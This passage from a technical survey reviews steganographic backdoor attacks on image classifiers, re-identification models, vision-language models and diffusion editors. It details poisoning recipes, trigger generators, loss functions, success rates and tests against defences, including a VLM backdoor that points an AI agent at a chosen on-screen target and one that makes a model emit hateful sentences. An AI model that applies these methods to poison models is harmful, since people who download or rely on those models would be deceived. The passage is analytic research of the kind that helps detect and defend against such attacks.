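The best evidence that a network can respond to the hidden message itself comes from another task, person re-identification, which means finding the same pedestrian in pictures from different cameras. The model ranks a gallery of photographs by their similarity to a query photograph. It has to work for people who were not in its training data, so the attacker cannot simply assign a trigger to each known class.

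*Invisible Backdoor Attack With Dynamic Triggers Against Person Re-Identification* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) solves this by making the message depend on the target person. The attack, DT-IBA, starts from a reference photograph of the person the attacker wants to impersonate. One network turns the photograph into a 128-bit identity hash, and a StegaStamp-style encoder then hides the hash in a photograph of someone else. For training, the researchers hid the hashes of people with odd identity numbers in pictures of people with even numbers and changed the labels to match.

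Many different hashes appear in this training set, each with its own label. The same encoder produced all the poisoned images, so the network cannot use the marks that the encoder leaves on all of them to determine the right label. ISSBA's training data do not pair different strings with different labels in this way.

The attack succeeds when the target person appears among the ten highest-ranked gallery images. The preprint *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Dynamic Triggers against Person Re-identification* (2022) reports results at a poisoning rate of about 38 per cent on two standard collections of pedestrian photographs. The attack's success rate was 91.86 to 99.91 per cent on Market-1501 and 80.43 to 93.36 per cent on DukeMTMC-reID. On clean Market-1501 queries, the backdoored models placed the right person in the top ten at least 97 per cent of the time. The largest loss of accuracy on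 clean queries was on DukeMTMC-reID, where one model fell from 96.63 to 91.56 per cent.

A poisoning rate of 38 per cent is very high, but the attack spreads the false labels over hundreds of people, so no single identity gains a conspicuous number of images, unlike ISSBA's target class. Sun and colleagues point out that re-identification datasets have only about a dozen images per person, and that a conventional attack with one target would clearly distort them.

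Sun and colleagues also tried adding the reference photograph's 2,048 features directly to the pixels, without the hash or the encoder, and success fell to 12.7 per cent. Replacing the hash with random noise reduced success to 0.83 per cent. That is about chance level, since the test set has 750 people and ten randomly chosen images would include the target at most about 1.3 per cent of the time.

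It is unclear from the description of the noise test whether the noise replaced the hash during training, at test time or both, so the test may not be the missing wrong-string experiment it resembles. The preprint gives different figures, 1.3 per cent at a poisoning rate of 39 per cent and 29.6 per cent at 49 per cent. Fresh noise in each image would carry no information about the target, so no model could reach 29.6 per cent with it. The noise in that run must have been linked to the target, perhaps by staying the same for each person. If so, the test compared two kinds of code rather than a right string with a wrong one.

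How the network uses the hash is also uncertain. In the formal statement of the attack's goal, the query and the matching gallery image both carry the trigger for the same target. The network would then only have to detect that the two hidden codes match, without linking a code to anyone's appearance. Sun and colleagues' stated use of MD5, a standard function that turns any data into 128 scrambled bits, supports this reading. Similar inputs give unrelated MD5 codes, so a code would contain no usable information about what an unfamiliar person looks like.

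If the gallery images must carry the code too, an attacker who can alter only the query cannot impersonate anyone. Escaping recognition is easier, because the network only has to stop matching the altered query with genuine pictures of the same person. With the trigger, the right person appeared in the top ten for at most 1.07 per cent of Market-1501 queries.

The attack succeeded most often with 128-bit messages and less often with shorter or longer ones. Sun and colleagues explain that 64 bits hold too little identity information, while messages longer than 128 bits damage the image.

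### Triggers without a fixed string

Two later attacks also give each image its own trigger pattern, but they hide no common string in it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) describe the first in *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder*. They mark an image visibly, either by mixing in 20 per cent random noise or by colouring its corner points or its edges dark red, and then pass it through a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to restore the original picture. The errors that remain in the restored image are the trigger. They contain no message for a decoder to read, so the method is steganography only in the loose sense.

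Training this autoencoder took less than three minutes and making a triggered image took at most 26 milliseconds, both far quicker than ISSBA. These are the results at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent on 200 ImageNet classes, with the success rate at 1 per cent for comparison:

| Visible mark | Clean accuracy | Success at 10% | Success at 1% | PSNR | Success with swapped triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
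| Noise | 85.94% | 99.87% | 93.74% | 24.8 dB | 0.21% |
| Corners | 85.92% | 99.83% | 95.08% | 25.1 dB | 0.08% |
| Edges | 85.78% | 99.83% | 94.63% | 24.5 dB | 0.24% |

The clean model's accuracy was 86.26 per cent. On faces, the success rate stayed above 99.5 per cent even with 1 per cent of the data poisoned. Autoencoders trained on one dataset also worked for poisoning the other.

Zhang and colleagues criticise ISSBA because its triggers often work on the wrong image, and they present their own low swapped-trigger rates (at most 1.52 per cent on faces) as an advantage. But a general mark could produce the same rates. Autoencoders tend to lose fine detail, and a PSNR of about 25 dB, or a typical change of about 15 levels, suggests that this one lost a lot. If the classifier learned to recognise slightly blurred pictures, a swapped trigger would fail because it would contain the detail missing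 from a different image, and adding that to a sharp picture would not blur it. The classifier would still have learned a simple property shared by all the poisoned images.

Noise, corners and edges gave nearly identical results, which fits this explanation because all three went through the same kind of autoencoder. Running unmarked images through the autoencoder would be an easy way to check this, but Zhang and colleagues do not report doing so. A journal version, *IsBad* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025), reports the same 99.8 per cent success rate and adds tests against two more defences.

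The other attack hides a picture made from the image's own features. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *SATBA*, begin with a clean model of the same design as the victim's and work out which parts of each image it responds to most strongly. To do this, they add up the responses of all the filters in a layer at each position, rescale the totals so that they sum to one, enlarge the result to the size of the image, and average over several layers. This gives a map of attention weights *W*(*x*). They multiply the map, pixel by pixel, by a description *l*(*x*) of the image's edges or textures:

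$$t(x)=l(x)\odot W(x).$$

The product *t*(*x*) is the trigger pattern. A U-Net hides it in the image, and a second network learns to recover it, much as in Baluja's system for hiding one picture in another. Zhou and colleagues tested the attack at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The attacker does not control training but, unlike in ISSBA, must know the victim's network design.

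SATBA is steganography in the strict sense because the hidden pattern can be recovered, but the pattern differs in every image, so the classifier cannot succeed by learning a single fixed one. It could learn what all the patterns have in common, or the traces left by the network that hides them.

*Invisible backdoor attack with attention and steganography* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea further and compared two versions of the attack on four datasets. One hides the attention-based trigger with a steganographic network, and the other mixes it directly into the image. Both were effective, but the steganographic version was harder to see and more resistant to defences.

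### Keeping the correct labels

Except for GhostEncoder, which works without labels, the attacks described so far in this section rely on false labels. *Invisible Intruders* (2024) describes a clean-label version, in which every label matches the picture. This is difficult because the classifier can learn to label a triggered photograph of a cat "cat" from the cat itself, so training puts little pressure on it to learn the trigger.

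The attack therefore uses an autoencoder to disturb the features that identify the image's class. A cat still looks like a cat to a person, but these features are weaker, so the classifier comes to depend more on the trigger. A separate network, modelled on image steganography, hides a trigger pattern that varies from image to image. FRIB, the wavelet attack described earlier, also alters an image's features before hiding a trigger in it.

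### Models taken from phone apps

BARWM, an attack by Wei and colleagues, targets finished models. Many Android apps include an image classifier that runs on the phone, and its file is often unprotected. Wei and colleagues collected 38,387 apps and found 89 models in 66 of them. Forty of the models classified images. They could establish both the purpose and the class labels for 11 of those, including models that recognise banknotes, traffic signs, retinal diseases and pneumonia.

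They rebuilt each of the 11 in a form that could be trained further and collected new images to match its labels. They poisoned some of these with a StegaStamp-style encoder, retrained the model and converted it back to the phone format. The original training data were not needed, and the model's structure did not change. The table gives averages over the 11 models:

| Attack | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
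|---|---|---|
| None | 91.22% | – |
| BadNets | 90.83% | 95.34% |
| Faint random noise | 90.98% | 95.64% |
| DeepPayload | 87.90% | 83.88% |
| BARWM | 91.15% | 96.38% |

DeepPayload, an earlier attack, adds a separate trigger detector to the model, which anyone who inspects the model's structure can see. BARWM clearly outperformed DeepPayload but beat BadNets by only one percentage point. BARWM's success rate on individual models ranged from 86.39 to 100 per cent. Encoding a string separately into each image seems to do little to strengthen a backdoor, so its main benefit is concealment.

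BARWM's triggered images had a PSNR of 26.4 dB on ImageNet and 27.4 dB on traffic signs, close to ISSBA's figures. BARWM also reduced clean accuracy by 2.69 to 8.81 percentage points on four standard ImageNet classifiers. BadNets reduced it more on all four, so the retraining may have caused much of the loss.

The experiments tested altered models, but not how to get an altered app onto someone's phone. Delivering the trigger is also difficult. Wei and colleagues imagine a security camera that classifies a rifle as a mobile phone when a trigger appears in the scene. But the encoder needs the finished picture to calculate the trigger, and a camera takes a slightly different picture each time. The attacker would have to alter the image file between the camera and the model, or hold up a print of an encoded photograph and hope that it filled most of the camera's view.

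The trigger must survive any resizing or compression before the image reaches the classifier. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) address robustness, data transformation and trigger perceivability in *A Trigger-Perceivable Backdoor Attack Framework Driven by Image Steganography*.

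## Choosing the model's output with a hidden instruction in words

In ISSBA, the hidden string works like a password that always leads to the same label. An attacker would have far more control if they chose the output later, for each image, and hid that choice in the trigger. The model would then have to tell different hidden contents apart. Early attacks of this kind specified a class by number, and later ones describe the desired output in ordinary words.

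### Choosing a class by number

SFIBA gives every class its own small square of the image. Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, instead trained a trigger generator, a network *g* that takes an image *x* and a class number *c* and produces a faint pattern to add to the image:

$$T(c,x)=x+g(c,x),\qquad \|g(c,x)\|_\infty\le 0.05 .$$

Pixel values run from 0 to 1 here, so 0.05 is about 13 of the usual 255 levels. Doan and colleagues trained the generator and the classifier together. At a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, the attack succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time on the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, and clean accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points. At the same poisoning rate, a version of BadNets with a different patch for each class succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

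*M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (Hou, Hua and colleagues, 2022) uses a hidden picture to choose the class. To make a classifier classify a frog as a ship, the attacker hides a grey version of a ship photograph from the training set in the frog picture. Each of the *N* target classes has *M* such photographs, any of which can trigger it. A U-Net trained with a recovery network and an adversary like HiDDeN's hides the photograph. The attacker supplies only training data.

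With four target classes and one photograph for each, the attack succeeded on 99.70 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at a PSNR of 44.9 dB. JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the success rate to 47.65 per cent. When Hou and colleagues trained the U-Net alone, the success rate was 11.08 per cent, and adding the recovery network raised it to 99.36 per cent. Without training to make the photograph recoverable, the U-Net probably hid too little of it for a classifier to learn. As in DT-IBA, different hidden contents lead to different labels, so the classifier cannot rely on marks common to all the stego images.

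### Imperio: from an instruction to a pattern

With Marksman and M-to-N, the attacker has to know the classifier's list of classes and pick one. Chow, Wei and Yu (2024), in *Imperio*, let the attacker write an instruction instead, such as "just a household item". Making the trigger takes three steps:

1. A language model reads the instruction. Chow and colleagues mainly used Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, and took its internal state at the end of the text, a long list of numbers, as a summary of the meaning.
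2. A small generator network turns this list into a pattern the size of the image.
3. The attacker scales the pattern down and adds it to the image.

With *M* for the language model, *G* for the generator and *I* for the instruction, the triggered image is

$$T(x;I)=\operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\big[x+\varepsilon\tanh\big(G(M(I))\big)\big],\qquad \varepsilon=0.05 .$$

The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, so no pixel value can change by more than 0.05, the same limit as in Marksman. Clipping keeps the result between black and full brightness. Even if every value changed by the full 0.05, the PSNR would be 26 dB.

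The generator never receives the image *x*, so a given instruction produces the same pattern for every image, apart from the clipping, and the attacker can store and reuse it. The triggers, which Chow and colleagues call "contextually adaptive", adapt to the instruction and the list of classes, not to the image.

They train the classifier *F* and the generator together and leave the language model as it is. In each batch *B* of training images, 90 per cent stay clean (*B*₁). The other 10 per cent (*B*₂) each get a random target class *y′* and a random description of that class as the instruction. The loss is

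$$\frac{|B_1|}{|B|}\sum_{B_1}\mathrm{CE}\big(F(x),y\big)+\frac{|B_2|}{|B|}\sum_{B_2}\mathrm{CE}\big(F(T(x;I)),y'\big),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the classifier gives the desired label a lower probability. These are the results for descriptions that Chow and colleagues had used in training:

| Dataset | Classes | Clean accuracy without backdoor | Clean accuracy with backdoor | Attack success rate |
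|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (grey pictures of clothes) | 10 | 93.28% | 93.11% | 99.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 92.37% | 92.53% | 99.99% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 55.69% | 54.39% | 99.83% |

### Unseen and indirect instructions

Marksman performs as well with plain class numbers, so the reason to use language is to handle instructions that did not appear in training. Chow and colleagues help their attack do this by training it on several alternative descriptions of each class written by GPT-4, such as "jet" and "aviation machine" for an aeroplane. They also wrap each instruction in a prompt that lists the classifier's classes and asks the language model to recommend one.

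For the test, GPT-4 wrote ten further descriptions of each class, 2,000 in all for Tiny-ImageNet. The full method succeeded with 83.75 per cent of these unseen descriptions on Tiny-ImageNet and 98.57 per cent on CIFAR-10. The Tiny-ImageNet results show how much each feature contributed:

| Training method | Success with seen instructions | Success with unseen instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Class names only | 99.92% | 9.60% |
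| Class names and the prompt | 99.97% | 12.46% |
| Alternative descriptions | 99.80% | 69.07% |
| Alternative descriptions and the prompt | 99.83% | 83.75% |

The success rate also depends on the language model. With BERT, an older and much smaller one, it was 41.83 per cent for unseen descriptions on Tiny-ImageNet. GPT-4 wrote the training and test descriptions from the same prompt, so the test descriptions probably resemble the training ones more than an attacker's own wording would.

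The attacker can also give an indirect instruction that several classes would satisfy. Given a picture of a cannon, the instruction "any house pet" made the classifier answer "Labrador retriever", and "any house pet but no dogs" made it answer "guinea pig". Less convincingly, "Make sure it can be shipped via USPS" made it classify a picture of a scorpion as a dining table. Chow and colleagues show these examples but give no success rate for indirect instructions. They also warn that Imperio inherits language models' weaknesses, including trouble with numbers and negation.

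Very little of this language reaches the classifier. A choice among 200 classes carries less than eight bits of information, about as much as one letter of the "Apple" string. The attacker's language model and generator interpret the instruction and draw a pattern that the classifier has learned to associate with a class. An attacker could get much the same control from a program that sorts instructions into classes and looks up a stored pattern for each class.

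Chow and colleagues compared Imperio with an idealised version of that simpler design. Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP), a repair method that removes suspicious neurons, could eliminate the simpler backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy, but it could not do the same for Imperio's. They think this is because slightly different descriptions produce slightly different patterns, so the classifier learns to respond to a family of patterns instead of a single one. A version trained with alternative descriptions but no prompt resisted RNP about as well as the full method, which supports this explanation.

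### Imperio's own defence tests

The paper tests Imperio and Marksman against nine defences on Tiny-ImageNet. Six of the results are below, with the undefended models for comparison. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then attack success rate:

| Defence | Imperio | Marksman |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.39% / 99.43% | 53.87% / 100% |
| JPEG compression of the input | 53.20% / 84.47% | 54.02% / 1.64% |
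| Median filter on the input | 24.62% / 99.75% | 18.58% / 5.95% |
| Fine-tuning | 43.62% / 96.32% | 49.64% / 5.54% |
| Pruning inactive neurons, then fine-tuning | 43.36% / 97.26% | 48.67% / 5.48% |
| RNP | 37.83% / 95.03% | 36.49% / 23.49% |
| I-BAU (a form of unlearning) | 0.47% / 0.34% | 0.47% / 0.49% |

JPEG compression at quality 85 almost eliminated Marksman's triggers without reducing clean accuracy, but Imperio's mostly survived. I-BAU stopped both attacks only by ruining the classifier. Chow and colleagues tried to tune each defence to lose no more than 5 per cent of clean accuracy, but several could not meet that target. Their results therefore suggest both that Imperio is hard to remove and that these defences perform badly on this small, not very accurate classifier.

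In the main experiments the attacker controls training, but Imperio also works through poisoned data alone. Chow and colleagues used a finished generator to poison 5 per cent of Tiny-ImageNet, then trained a different type of network from scratch on the resulting dataset. The new network followed 92.84 per cent of seen instructions and 69.28 per cent of unseen ones. At a poisoning rate of 20 per cent, the figures were 99.10 and 79.44 per cent.

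### IAG: telling a model where to look

A vision-language model can answer in free text instead of choosing from a list of labels, as a classifier must. One use of these models is visual grounding, which means locating an object in an image from a description. For example, if a user asks for the man on the left, the model outputs the coordinates of a box around him. Software agents that operate websites use grounding to find the right button.

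In *IAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025; published at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2026), the attacker hides in the image a description of an object they have chosen, and the VLM locates that object whatever the user asks for. On a web page, the object might be an advertisement or a malicious link. To plant the backdoor, the attacker fine-tunes an existing VLM and publishes it for others to download.

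Unlike Imperio's generator, IAG's takes the picture as well as the text. It is a U-Net with cross-attention, a mechanism that lets the processing of the picture draw on the words of the description. If *z* is the description in numerical form, the triggered image is

$$x'=x+G(x,z).$$

The attacker turns the description into *z* using the embedding layer of a clean copy of the VLM. This layer assigns a list of numbers to each word or part of a word.

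The poisoned examples come from photographs in which people have already labelled several objects. For each one, Li and colleagues choose one object as the attacker's target and write the user's question about another. The training answer gives the target's location. The VLM and the U-Net train together on the loss

$$L=L_{\mathrm{LM}}+0.5\,\big(L_{\mathrm{pix}}+0.05\,L_{\mathrm{LPIPS}}\big).$$

*L*<sub>LM</sub> penalises wrong words and coordinates in the VLM's answers for both clean and triggered images. *L*<sub>pix</sub> is the average change in pixel value between the cover and the stego image, and *L*<sub>LPIPS</sub> is the LPIPS distance between them. When Li and colleagues doubled the weight on the two image terms, PSNR on RefCOCO rose from 32.0 to 33.8 dB, but the success rate fell from 66.9 to 48.7 per cent.

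They tested three open models at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent. RefCOCO, RefCOCO+, RefCOCOg and Flickr30k Entities contain photographs, and ShowUI contains web pages. On photographs, the attack succeeds when the model's box and the target's box overlap by more than half of the area that they cover together. On web pages, the centre of the model's box must fall inside the target. Li and colleagues also adapted Imperio's generator to the task. Each cell gives IAG's success rate and then that of the adapted Imperio:

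| Dataset | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InternVL-2.5-8B | Ferret-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 58.9% / 55.2% | 66.9% / 65.5% | 48.9% / 35.6% |
| RefCOCO+ | 54.7% / 51.1% | 68.1% / 63.8% | 40.7% / 34.8% |
| RefCOCOg | 47.3% / 45.3% | 50.2% / 52.4% | 35.3% / 27.5% |
| Flickr30k Entities | 40.0% / 33.6% | 45.8% / 34.5% | 53.8% / 48.1% |
| ShowUI | 25.7% / 20.7% | 32.3% / 16.0% | 34.7% / 26.0% |

These rates are far lower than those of the attacks on classifiers, partly because the task is harder. Without a backdoor, InternVL finds the object the user asks for in 90.3 per cent of RefCOCO cases and 76.7 per cent of ShowUI cases. The backdoor lowered clean accuracy on these validation sets by at most 2.9 percentage points. InternVL also got worse at other tasks, falling from 82.7 to 78.4 per cent on MMBench, a general test for VLMs.

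Giving the generator access to the picture made a difference of only a few points for LLaVA and InternVL on the three RefCOCO datasets. On RefCOCOg, Imperio's generator did slightly better with InternVL. The advantage of access to the picture was clearest for InternVL on web pages, which can contain hundreds of possible targets.

The attack rarely works without the backdoor. When Li and colleagues trained the U-Net against a clean InternVL, the model located the target in only 4.2 per cent of RefCOCO cases. Writing "Here is the grounding target" on the object in the image worked 3.8 per cent of the time.

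### Does the model read the description?

In one test, Li and colleagues showed InternVL the trigger pattern without the photograph. The model still gave the target's location in 63.0 per cent of RefCOCO cases, compared with 66.9 per cent for the complete stego image. They conclude that the pattern already contains cues about the target's meaning.

The trigger must contain more than the description, though. A model that learned only the word "hamburger" from the trigger could not locate the hamburger in a new photograph. The U-Net receives the photograph as input, so it could find the hamburger and mark its position in the pattern, or copy a faint outline of the whole scene into the pattern.

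Li and colleagues argue that the U-Net does not work as an object detector. When they named an object that was not in the picture, the VLM's grounding accuracy still fell by more than 50 percentage points on every dataset tested. They say a detector would have failed to produce an effective trigger. This is weak evidence, because a detector that looks for a missing object may mark the wrong place, which would also mislead the VLM.

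The adapted Imperio is more informative because its generator doesn't receive the photograph, so its patterns cannot contain the target's location. It still misled InternVL on RefCOCO almost as often as IAG did. A VLM can evidently learn to get a description from a hidden pattern and then find the object itself. It is unclear whether the VLM does this with IAG's triggers or follows a location that the U-Net has marked.

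### Defences and limits of IAG

IAG's triggers have a PSNR of 31.5 to 32.1 dB, which means pixel values typically change by about six levels. Li and colleagues call the triggers unnoticeable, reasoning that changes with a PSNR above 30 dB are usually invisible, but they don't report testing this with human viewers.

In tests with InternVL on RefCOCO, most defences barely affected the attack:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
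|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 66.9% |
| Median filter | 89.1% | 66.9% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Retraining on clean data | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Storing the weights in eight bits | 89.5% | 66.2% |
| PAR, a repair method for image–text models | 88.8% | 66.1% |

Two methods that look for poisoned examples also failed to stop the attack. On RefCOCO, JPEG compression reduced clean accuracy more than attack success. On RefCOCOg, it reduced attack success more, from 50.2 to 41.4 per cent, while clean accuracy fell from 84.6 to 82.0 per cent.

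Making a trigger is quick, and the whole attack adds at most 60 milliseconds to the VLM's response time. But the pattern covers the entire image and depends on its contents. An attacker who controls only one advertisement on a page could not apply it in the form tested, because that would require altering the whole screenshot or everything in it.

The method also works on questions about images. Li and colleagues trained LLaVA to answer with any of 1,000 hateful sentences, chosen by hiding the sentence in the picture. The attack succeeded 95.5 per cent of the time on OK-VQA and 95.0 per cent on VQAv2. FreqDoor, by contrast, needed a newly trained model for each new text. However, all 1,000 sentences had appeared in IAG's training, so its test does not show that the attacker can choose a new sentence after training.

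### A backdoor that accepts new captions

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, aimed to let the attacker choose a caption that did not appear in training. They call this a programmable backdoor. The attacker contributes poisoned image–caption pairs but does not change the victim's training procedure.

To make the poisoned examples, Lin and colleagues paste a small unrelated picture into the top left corner of a normal image and replace the caption with a description of the small picture. For example, a photograph of a street with a tiny pig in the corner gets a caption about a pig. Because the small picture keeps changing, the VLM cannot memorise particular pairs, so it learns to describe whatever is in the corner and ignore the rest.

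After training, the attacker could paste in any new picture and get its description, but anyone would see it. Lin and colleagues therefore replace the picture with a faint pattern that produces similar features in an image encoder. Let Φ be a publicly available encoder, *z* the caption the attacker wants, *t*(*z*) a small picture that matches it and δ the pattern. They look for

$$\delta(z)=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_x\big\|\Phi(x\text{ with }\delta\text{ added in the corner})-\Phi(x\text{ with }t(z)\text{ pasted in the corner})\big\|_2 .$$

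The program adjusts a single pattern so that, on average over many images *x*, the encoder's features are as close as possible to those it would produce if the real picture were there. The resulting pattern works on most images. The limit ε is 8 or 16 levels out of 255. If no suitable picture exists, the attacker can create one from the caption with an image generator.

The VLMs had not seen any of the test captions during poisoning. The table gives the success rates on Flickr8k and then Flickr30k, two collections of everyday photographs:

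| Trigger | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen3-VL | MiniGPT-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted picture | 92.00% / 88.33% | 80.33% / 75.33% | 81.67% / 82.33% |
| Pattern, at most 8 levels | 69.00% / 64.67% | 60.67% / 57.33% | 64.67% / 63.00% |
| Pattern, at most 16 levels | 86.00% / 86.00% | 77.67% / 80.33% | 82.33% / 81.67% |
| Visible patch without a recognisable subject | 87.67% / 89.33% | 84.33% / 84.67% | 85.67% / 83.33% |

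An attack succeeds if the VLM's caption is close enough in meaning to the attacker's. A separate language model scores the similarity of each pair of captions, with a cutoff of 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. The attacker therefore controls the gist of the caption but not its wording.

By the same measure, 43.33 per cent of a clean LLaVA's captions count as successes when the real picture is pasted in, because the model often mentions the picture even without a backdoor. With the 16-level pattern, only 1.67 per cent of the clean model's captions do, so nearly all of the 86 per cent comes from the backdoor.

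Lin and colleagues also adapted IAG to write captions. With its image penalty, it succeeded on 69.42 per cent of trigger–caption pairs seen in poisoning and 37.33 per cent of unseen ones. Without the penalty, the figures were 98.00 and 49.67 per cent. Their own 16-level pattern succeeded on 90.57 and 86.00 per cent. They suggest that captions are longer and more complex than the short object descriptions IAG was designed for.

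A more realistic test used 200 pictures that the image generator Stable Diffusion XL made from Flickr8k captions, one per caption. The 16-level patterns succeeded 83.68 per cent of the time and the 8-level patterns 53.68 per cent.

### What limits the programmable backdoor

The "arbitrary" captions are in practice limited to those a small picture can illustrate. Lin and colleagues mention spreading disinformation about an event as a possible use, but the captions they tested describe ordinary visible scenes and objects. It is hard to see what picture would make a VLM produce a particular web address or a false date. The success rate also depends on the picture's resolution. The corner picture measured 64 by 64 pixels in the main tests. With 32 by 32 pictures, the 16-level pattern's success rate on LLaVA fell to 55.00 per cent on Flickr8k.

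The hidden pattern is also easier to notice than its limit of 16 levels suggests, because Lin and colleagues blur the corner slightly before adding it. Someone might notice a soft square in an otherwise sharp photograph. In a test with one fixed caption and patterns fitted to 80 images, this blur raised the 8-level pattern's success on new images from 42.33 to 92.17 per cent.

The poisoned training images are even more conspicuous, because each has an obvious picture pasted into it and a caption that ignores the main scene. An inspector could find them without special tools. Lin and colleagues leave it to future work to hide the pasted picture during training and to keep the original captions.

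Making a new trigger takes about 320 seconds when it is fitted to 80 images and 1,600 seconds when it is fitted to 400. Fine-tuning a poisoned LLaVA took about 20 minutes, so making a new trigger may not be much faster than fine-tuning a new model. The main advantage is that the attacker does not need to get more poisoned data into the victim's training set.

The patterns are sensitive to changes in the image unless the attacker prepares for those changes. Lin and colleagues made more robust patterns by applying random transformations while fitting them. These patterns succeeded 93.5 per cent of the time on unaltered images, 86.83 per cent after the image was shrunk and padded, and 85.67 per cent after it was flipped. A repair method applied to the image encoder lowered the pasted picture's success rate only from 92.00 to 89.33 per cent.

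### The three attacks compared

| | Imperio | IAG | Programmable backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Controls training, or supplies data poisoned with a finished generator | Fine-tunes and publishes the model | Supplies poisoned data, then uses a public image encoder to make triggers |
| Does the pattern depend on the image? | No | Yes | No |
| Range of outputs | Any of the classifier's labels | The location of an object described in words | The gist of a caption that a small picture can illustrate |
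| Visibility | At most 13 levels per value, over the whole image | About 32 dB PSNR, over the whole image, with no fixed limit | At most 8 or 16 levels in one corner, plus a slight blur |

The range of outputs grows from left to right, though not because the attacks hide more text. Only IAG's generator turns the description directly into a pattern that suits the image. The programmable backdoor first turns the words into a picture and hides that picture's features, while Imperio reduces the words to a choice of label.

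### Is this steganography in the strict sense?

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) gives an exact definition that can serve as a test. With σ for the hiding function, σ⁻¹ for the decoder, *x* for the cover and *m* for the message, it reads:

$$\sigma^{-1}\big(\sigma(x,m)\big)=m\quad\text{for every }x\text{ and }m .$$

The definition was written for prompts to language models, but it applies equally well to images. None of the three attacks strictly meets it, because none recovers the attacker's exact words every time, though some come closer than others.

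Imperio comes close to steganography if the hidden message is the class the attacker chose. The backdoored classifier acts as the decoder and returns the right class for 99.83 per cent of seen instructions on Tiny-ImageNet. Imperio has not been shown to hide the instruction itself, because "refrigerator" and "food chilling appliance" lead to the same label, and Chow and colleagues did not train a decoder to tell from the image which one the attacker wrote. Imperio is therefore a text-keyed trigger, but the image need not contain the text in recoverable form.

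IAG's VLM sometimes appears to paraphrase the hidden description. When the attacker hid "woman with her hands on the table", the model answered "a woman putting her hands on a table" and gave her location. For "AntiVirus" it answered "virus pic". However, the VLM could have been describing the part of the image it had located. Li and colleagues' success rates count only the location, so they do not measure how much of the description the model recovers.

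Of the three, the programmable backdoor is the closest to steganography, because its output approximately reproduces the hidden caption, much as Baluja's networks do with a hidden photograph. Poisoning leaves LLaVA's image encoder unchanged, so a clean LLaVA receives the same hidden features as the backdoored one, but its output almost never mentions them. Poisoning trains the language part of the model to put them into words. No secret key protects the caption, and anyone with the same public encoder could try to train a decoder for it.

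## Hidden triggers in image generators and image editors

The programmable backdoor makes a model describe a hidden picture, while a backdoored image generator can draw it. The two attacks in this section target diffusion models, a common type of image generator, when someone uses them to edit an existing picture.

### How a trigger redirects a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes a picture *x*₀ with random noise ε, in proportions that depend on a step number *t*:

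$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon .$$

The number ᾱ<sub>t</sub> shrinks from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, often the thousandth, when almost nothing but noise remains. A network receives *x*<sub>t</sub> and the step number and learns to predict ε. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and works backwards. At each step it gets the network's prediction ε̂ and removes a little of it, which gives an image that is on average

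$$\mu=\frac{x_t-k_t\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}},\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}},\qquad k_t=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

An image editor can add noise to an existing picture up to some intermediate step, then remove the noise step by step. Another method gives the network the original picture, without noise, as an extra input at every step. In both methods the noise predictions depend on the input picture, so a network that has learned to recognise a trigger can shift every prediction in the same direction.

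Small deviations from a diffusion model's normal course add up if they point in the same direction. Yu, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured this in *DADet*, using pictures altered to mislead an ordinary diffusion model. At step 400, the deviation still pointed in nearly the same direction as at the start, with a cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). For random errors of the same size, the similarity was 0.28, because such errors largely cancel out.

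### Hiding the target in the input

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Parasite*, hide the attacker's target picture in the input image, and the backdoored model brings it out. They embed it in the DCT coefficients. If *x* is the cover image and *y* the target, the stego image is

$$x'=\mathrm{IDCT}\big(\mathrm{DCT}(x)+\lambda f(x,y)\big),$$

where IDCT is the inverse transform, *f* is an embedding rule that chooses frequency bands to suit the cover, and λ sets the strength.

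For clean images, training is normal and the network learns to predict ε. For a stego image, the attacker wants the network to treat *x*<sub>t</sub> as a noisy version of *y*. The noise it should predict, ε<sub>y</sub>, must therefore satisfy

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon_y .$$

But *x*<sub>t</sub> is really a noisy version of *x′*. Substituting that and solving for ε<sub>y</sub> gives the new training target:

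$$\varepsilon_y=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}=\varepsilon+\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,(x'-y).$$

Suppose a pixel is 0.2 in the stego image and 0.8 in the target, the noise is 1, and the picture and noise have weights of 0.8 and 0.6. The noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.76. A clean model should predict noise of 1, and removing that noise recovers the stego value of 0.2. The backdoored model should predict noise of (0.76 − 0.8 × 0.8) / 0.6 = 0.2, and removing that noise gives the target value of 0.8.

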